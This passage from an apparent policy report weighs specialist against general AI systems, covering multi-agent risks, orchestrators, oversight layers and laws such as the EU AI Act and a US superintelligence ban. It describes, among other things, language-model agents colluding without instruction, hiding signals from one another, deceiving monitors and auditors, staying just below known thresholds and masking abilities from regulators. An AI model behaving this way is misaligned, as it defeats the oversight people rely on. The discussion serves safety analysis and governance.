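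All the agents were general models, about 80% of them GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiments are evidence about the effects of connecting agents, not of making them narrow. Specialists might behave differently, depending on why the agents copied. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the record may supply a method that works. A narrow programming system could probably copy a working method even if it understood nothing about permission. A protein predictor couldn't use either the label or the method, because it can't read a team's record.

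### Collusion

Agents can copy a trick without a common plan, and they can also collude, or coordinate to somebody else's disadvantage, without instructions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up commodities or reduced competition without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so an audit of any single agent might have found nothing wrong. The far less intelligent pricing software at the German petrol stations may have done something similar. The paper also warns that agents could hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions.

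Sharing a base model may make collusion easier. Bengio and colleagues think collusion could arise naturally between copies of one superintelligent system, because they would share the same goals. Specialists fine-tuned from one general model are not exact copies, but they could still have much in common. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in common origins, since agents built on the same model may cooperate with less conflict. Whether that is good depends on what they are cooperating to do. An owner could reduce the risk by buying specialists from different developers, though their flaws might still overlap and they would probably hand work to each other less smoothly.

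### Who is responsible, and who would notice?

Suppose Agent C in the financial example mistakes thousands for millions. Agent D correctly calculates a trend from the wrong figures, Agent A writes a confident summary, and an investor loses money. If four companies own the four agents, each can blame another. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They recommend tamper-proof logs that let investigators trace an error to its source. They also suggest legal rules modelled on company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole instead of its individual employees.

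Company law is a good model for a stable group of agents with an owner, but it is harder to apply to agents that come together briefly for a single task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a related distinction between systems run by one organisation, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital that owns all its specialist agents can disconnect any of them, but a company whose agents buy services on the open internet has much less control, and some of the necessary safeguards may not be anyone's responsibility.

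It would also be hard to tell when a network had become generally capable. Developers can test a new model before releasing it, but a growing network has no release date, so there is no obvious time to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a group routinely solves but no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The group that writes financial reports already solves such tasks, so whether it counts as generally capable depends on how wide the range must be, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

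They would therefore also track how fast collective ability grows and whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected core. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which examines when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent, warns that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually. Detecting any of this requires seeing most of the messages between agents, which a company can do for its own agents but nobody can do for the whole internet.

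### Making the connections narrow too

One response to these problems is to restrict the connections between specialists as well as the specialists themselves. In the financial example, the owner could let Agent C send Agent D only a table with a year, a revenue figure and an income figure in each row. Instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page would not fit into the table, and neither would a persuasive argument or a tip about how to cheat. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar barriers between whole groups of agents. For instance, an agent that runs code could contact one that retrieves data only through a monitored gateway.

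Fixed connections make a collection less flexible. The table has no place for a note that the company changed its accounting methods, so Agent D might report a trend that isn't real. The collection can also do only the jobs that somebody has designed a connection for, so it will fail on the unforeseen requests that already made a portfolio expensive. Allowing free text would solve both problems but bring back most of the risks.

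People could approve important handovers, but they can't check everything. If a collection of specialists sent a million messages a day and one person could check 500, checking them all would take 2,000 people. Checking the riskiest 1% would take 20, provided something could identify that 1% correctly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

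Automatic checks can handle more messages. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them only 4.4 times. Vaid's results suggest that the system should also check work before other agents see it, and perhaps delete rejected work from the shared record, although Vaid has not tested deletion.

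Tomašev and colleagues assume that every individual safeguard will sometimes fail, so they combine four layers.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market rules | Charges for actions that burden others, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, automatic halts when activity surges |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a sealed-off place to run |
| Monitoring | Live indicators of risk, independent human overseers, searches for a developing core of highly capable agents |
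| Law and institutions | Liability, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can acquire |

Agents would trade services in a controlled market connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels. Pierucci and colleagues build on this proposal with explicit rules about who may act, what overseers can observe and what consequences each action has for the agent. The aim is to make following the rules an agent's best option, whatever its goals.

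The layers protect against one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons, and a network that can deceive its monitors might also deceive its auditors. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. Safety checks cost money, so agents that skip them could undercut those that don't. Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so some thresholds would have to be secret. The market also needs central enforcement, which powerful people or the network itself could take over. Many of the measures do not yet exist in a usable form.

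Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, for much the same reason that Drexler looked to the connections between components for transparency. That advantage shrinks if any member of the network is dangerous on its own.

### Does the orchestrator have to be a generalist?

Agent A is the hardest part of the collection to keep narrow. It has to interpret the request, determine what a financial report needs, choose the right agents and turn their results into a sensible summary. Merging the specialists into one model would remove the need for an orchestrator like Agent A, but it would produce a generalist.

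For routine work, the orchestrator can be ordinary software rather than an AI system. A programmer can write the sequence of steps once, and the software can repeat it for any number of companies, with a narrow writing system producing the summaries. A small router can also sort requests into known types. But when a request fits none of those types, something has to work out what it requires, and the request might be about anything.

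The model that coordinates the specialists can be small. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to direct search tools, specialist programming and mathematics models, and large general models. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

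The orchestrator was not narrow, however. Su and colleagues trained it on tasks from 10 domains, and they credit it with "a high degree of general reasoning ability" because it adapted to tasks very different from those in its training. It also relied on larger generalists, calling GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on a test of using software tools. The headline results therefore don't show how well it would direct only specialists. *E3-Orch* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator did better than a 3-billion-parameter one on every benchmark in its comparison, which gives developers a reason to make orchestrators more capable.

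A collection of specialists that can handle unforeseen requests probably needs some kind of generalist at its centre. Because that generalist can call on the specialists, it may be able to do as wide a range of things as the general agent the collection was meant to replace. For example, a generalist's mediocre hacking skills provide little protection if it can call an excellent hacking specialist.

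The strategy is still partly useful. The orchestrator can be much less capable than the best generalists, since the specialists do the hardest work. Its owner can let it propose plans but not carry them out, and can use ordinary software to block its access to specialists in hacking, persuasion or payments. These limits hold even if the orchestrator has bad goals, as long as the software is secure and the permitted specialists can't together supply the blocked skills.

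A hospital could run most of its work through fixed sequences and use the orchestrator only for requests that fit none of them, with a staff member approving each of its plans. This would be slower than a general agent on the jobs where a general agent is most useful. If the hospital removed the approval step to save time and gave the orchestrator more specialists to handle more requests, it would gradually rebuild the general agent it had meant to avoid.

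## Would developers and governments choose specialists?

A hospital may drop its approval step to save time, and anyone who runs a limited AI system faces the same pressure. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this pressure makes such limits unstable. If so, relying on specialists also requires stopping people from abandoning them.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, was answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, whose main example was Google Maps. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would also do the driving. Most software separates calculating from acting, so Karnofsky thought developers could build very capable systems that only did the calculating.

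Gwern's first objection is economic. People want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it, and a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare an insurance decision and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Removing the employee would save 10% of the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 minutes, and removing the employee would save 92% of the time. The case for removing people therefore gets stronger as the AI improves, even if they work as quickly and carefully as before.

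People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The second objection is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard question. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need, and many kinds of learning can save data in the same way. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to just answer, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

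That last argument is about performance, not the damage an agent can do when it acts badly. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Plenty of software, including most spreadsheets, has also stayed passive for decades. But AI companies have done roughly what Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, attributes this to agents making business sense and users wanting them.

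### Does the argument apply to breadth?

Gwern's argument is about agency, and most of the examples are narrow systems, such as a chess program that no longer needs a human partner but still plays only chess. If the argument is right, specialists will gain autonomy and permissions, which is a problem for anyone relying on a human to approve their actions, but it doesn't directly follow that they will become generalists.

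Part of it does extend to breadth. A customer usually wants the whole result, such as a business trip with the flights, visa and expense claim all dealt with. Every handover between specialists can cause delay, as human approval does. An agent that chooses its own sources of information may also need to search the web, read what it finds and write code to analyse it, which are all fairly general skills.

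The claim that an agent can always match a tool applies less well to generalists and specialists. An agent loses very little by choosing not to act, whereas each extra skill can take up some of a network's capacity or training budget. A generalist is therefore not guaranteed to match a specialist, and in experiments with related skills, neither consistently performed better.

The stronger reason to choose generalists is that they are easier to apply to new tasks. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a narrow system needs suitable data, an established method and specialist engineers, while applying a general model to another task takes only a prompt. Specialists can still be cheaper where a task is common and stable enough to repay the cost of building them. Companies would adopt those specialists even if they had no concern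 for safety, but they would keep a generalist for everything else.

### Paying for safety only where it matters

Safer systems might survive competition if people used them for only a few tasks. The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a company which pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. This assumes that the company pays on every task. If an ordinary system costs 1 unit per task, a safer one costs *m*, and a share *f* of tasks goes to the safer one, then

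average cost = 1 + *f*(*m* − 1)

A system that costs 100 times as much but handles only one task in a thousand raises the average cost by about 10%. If it handled one task in a hundred, the average cost would double.

The extra money could buy repeated checks of each action, a model chosen for transparency and vetted much more heavily than usual, or a specialist for a task too rare to justify one commercially. A $2 million specialist used 10,000 times costs $200 per use, which is far too expensive for summarising notes but cheap for a decision that could cause a catastrophe.

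It is difficult to identify which tasks should go to the safer system. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and an automatic filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. The safer system then handles about 1.1% of all tasks, mostly false alarms, and the average cost rises by 108%, compared with 10% if the filter were perfect. One dangerous task in 20 still goes to the ordinary system.

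Organisations can reduce this problem by designing the work so that few systems can do anything dangerous. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests. An AI company could similarly let only heavily vetted systems change the code that trains its next model.

Even then, a task's importance can depend on how its output is used later. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI-written summary of a police incident, which seems like a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Selective spending also doesn't protect against an ordinary system that behaves dangerously during a harmless task, so it suits misuse and foreseeable accidents better than loss of control.

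### Microsoft's domain-limited systems

Most leading AI companies sell general agents, though some also build specialists, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Microsoft has come closer than most to presenting specialisation as a safety strategy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, then head of its AI division, wrote that the aim was to build very advanced systems that work on particular problems, tend to be limited to one domain and have restricted autonomy.

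One of Suleyman's goals was expert-level medical AI, but the company's best-known step toward it, a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, used general-purpose language models to simulate a panel of doctors. Another goal was an AI companion for everyone, which would need to talk about many subjects. "Domain-limited" here seems to describe the products' intended uses more than the underlying models' abilities.

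In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. These rules limit how a model behaves, and a fully general model could follow all of them.

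### A rule for the police

Relins and Birks, writing about policing in the United Kingdom, favor specialists more directly. They recommend that an agency choose a narrow tool whenever one could do the job and the agency has the data, methods and expertise to build it. If no narrow tool is viable, they say the agency should record this before it adopts a general one.

They argue that building a narrow tool forces people to do much of the safety work, because the tool won't function unless its builders define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors. With a general model, an agency can skip all of this and still get fluent answers. A general model can also make human oversight harder. An officer can combine a facial-recognition score with other evidence, but may have to redo a long AI-written analysis to check it properly.

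They don't claim that narrow tools are always safe, and they cite research on biased facial recognition and crime prediction. They argue that researchers could measure those faults because the tasks were well defined.

The rule has a large gap, which they acknowledge. In many cases, they write, there will be no viable narrow tool, because the training data don't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. The third reason is the easiest to abuse. Almost any development project can look too expensive compared with writing a prompt, so an agency that wanted a general model could usually write a plausible explanation, and someone outside the agency would have to review it.

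Relins and Birks also recommend that police forces stop using general models operationally until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular policing tasks. If forces followed both recommendations, people would have to do any job for which no narrow tool was viable. That would be hard for forces, which are considering AI largely because they are short of money and staff.

### How the law separates narrow from general

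The European Union's AI Act gives general-purpose models their own legal category. Article 3(63) defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. Developers have to document these models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer then has further duties, such as testing for serious dangers. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model trained only to play chess, transcribe speech or model the weather can fall outside the category even if its training used a lot of computing.

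The Act separately regulates high-risk uses, including sorting job applications and some kinds of police risk assessment, whether the system is narrow or general. It doesn't require or advise anyone to choose a specialist. The duties on general models may encourage specialisation slightly, but a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally escapes most of them. Under the guidelines, the company becomes responsible for the fine-tuned model as a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

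In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the bill, described superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced refers to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Under either wording, a specialist such as a protein predictor would remain legal however good it became.

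The bill's other tests don't depend on breadth. It also counts as superintelligent any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, identifies two of these as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. A specialist that only hacked could therefore be illegal.

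This is a sensible way to treat breadth if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because an AI would need skills such as hacking and AI research to escape. It also makes the ban very wide. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors described existing models as able to hack and to automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

A third part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter. AlphaFold, which took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4, would fall far below the threshold. A specialist medical system fine-tuned from a leading general model might reach it if regulators counted the original model's training.

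The table compares how the three approaches would probably classify some systems.

| System | EU AI Act | Relins and Birks's rule | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor trained only on proteins | Probably outside the general-purpose category | Narrow | Probably allowed |
| Police note summariser built on a general model | Contains a general-purpose model, but may not count as a general-purpose system | General | Depends on the underlying model |
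| Expert hacking system trained only on code | Depends on how many distinct tasks it can do | Narrow | Banned |

The second row shows a disagreement over whether a restricted product built on a general model is itself general-purpose. Under Article 3(66) of the EU's Act, a general-purpose *system* must itself be able to serve a variety of purposes, so a tightly restricted product might not qualify. Relins and Birks would classify a product by its model, even if the product is restricted, and would treat a whole chain of programs as general if a general model performed any step in it. By that standard, nearly every specialist medical system in this report's comparisons would count as a generalist.

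Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees at leading AI companies support the American bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a shorter bill that would target AI's ability to build better AI, however broad or narrow the system is. In Britain, a Labour MP has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

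### Could a regulator tell that a system is narrow?

Training computation is the easiest thing to check, because large training runs need enormous numbers of chips, but it is a poor measure of breadth. A weather model could use a lot of computation and still be narrow, and a small model distilled from a leading generalist could hold a conversation about almost anything despite using little.

A regulator could also test the system on tasks outside its field. If the regulator picks 300 of these tasks at random and the system fails all of them, the statistical rule used for jet engines gives about 95% confidence that the system can do fewer than 1% of such tasks. That would be good evidence that the system is generally narrow, but the few tasks it can do might include hacking, so the regulator would need to test dangerous skills separately.

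Such a test also assumes that the system's performance reflects its abilities. A developer could train a model to fail at everything outside its field, or put a filter in front of it, without removing the underlying skills. According to its sponsors' summary, the American bill also covers systems that can "easily be modified" to have the forbidden abilities. To apply that standard, a regulator would have to fine-tune the model and see how quickly the missing skills appeared. Experiments on removing knowledge from models suggest that very little training could restore those skills, so many supposed specialists would fail to meet the standard.

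The most informative evidence is probably a system's history. If records show that a network started from random weights and learned only from protein data, there is no reason to suspect that it can write a fraudulent email. If it started as a copy of a general model, the developer should have to show that the general abilities are gone. Relins and Birks's standard is therefore fairly practical, because testers can apply it by checking which model a product uses instead of measuring everything the product can do. The standard could be unfair to a developer who had distilled a narrow system from a generalist, and it depends on honest records. A regulator would need the power to inspect training data and computer logs, and might repeat part of the training to see whether the results matched.

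Permissions need a different kind of inspection because an owner can change them in minutes. A regulator that approved a programming specialist with no internet access would know little about what the system could do a week later. Ongoing access to configuration records would help, but inspectors would have to monitor every user of the system as well as the company that trained it.

### Who gains by breaking the rules?

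A company that kept using a generalist while its competitors gave theirs up would gain most on the jobs that no specialist could do. In the earlier example of a 50-specialist portfolio, a generalist could attempt the unforeseen requests for $122.5 million less than paying people to handle them. A company that ignored a ban could keep that saving, or offer its customers a service that no law-abiding rival could match. It would keep all the benefit while exposing everyone to the risk of losing control of the AI.

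Companies might be most tempted to sell only specialists while privately using a generalist for their AI research, which outsiders would find hard to detect. The American bill tries to prevent this by banning the possession and internal use of prohibited systems as well as their sale. According to Cappelletti, some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

Individual staff can also choose general AI when their employer has chosen a specialist system. Relins and Birks note that general AI has spread through public services as much because staff started using it themselves as because of official decisions. If a police force bought an excellent narrow tool for sorting reports, officers might still paste those reports into a chatbot because it also writes the covering email. A ban on the largest future models would not stop this, since people can already download capable general models.

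Countries face the same temptation on a larger scale. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere. Compliance would be easier to check if such an agreement limited very large training runs, which need buildings full of chips, than if it required every country's systems to be narrow. But that limit would restrict some specialists and miss some generalists.

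### What a ban on generality would give up

Choosing specialists would mean losing some help with ordinary work. Relins and Birks cite a UK government review that estimates fully digitising public services could save more than £45 billion a year, with AI automation as one of the main means. These savings have not happened yet, and not all of them would come from general models. But much of the work involves letters, reports and unusual requests, which are hard to build specialists for.

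Choosing specialists would also mean losing some discoveries. By July 2026, work with Claude Fable, a general model from Anthropic, had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if polynomial formulas turn one set of numbers into another and pass a certain test from calculus, other polynomial formulas can always recover the original numbers. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

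A specialist mathematics system might have found it too. AlphaGeometry2 reached a high standard after training on geometry alone, and a ban could allow similar systems for algebra. But a good mathematics specialist may need training in programming and other subjects. Someone would also have had to decide in advance that the problem was worth building a specialist for, whereas a mathematician with a general model can try an idea right away.

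The example also shows that the benefits a government gives up depend heavily on what exactly it bans. A model can propose a counterexample without a bank account, email access or permission to act unsupervised, and a person or a simple program can check the answer. A government could have strictly limited what general models may do without preventing this discovery, but a ban on building them would have ruled out making it this way. Limits would sacrifice much less than a ban, but the general model would still exist, and its developer would have to keep it under control.
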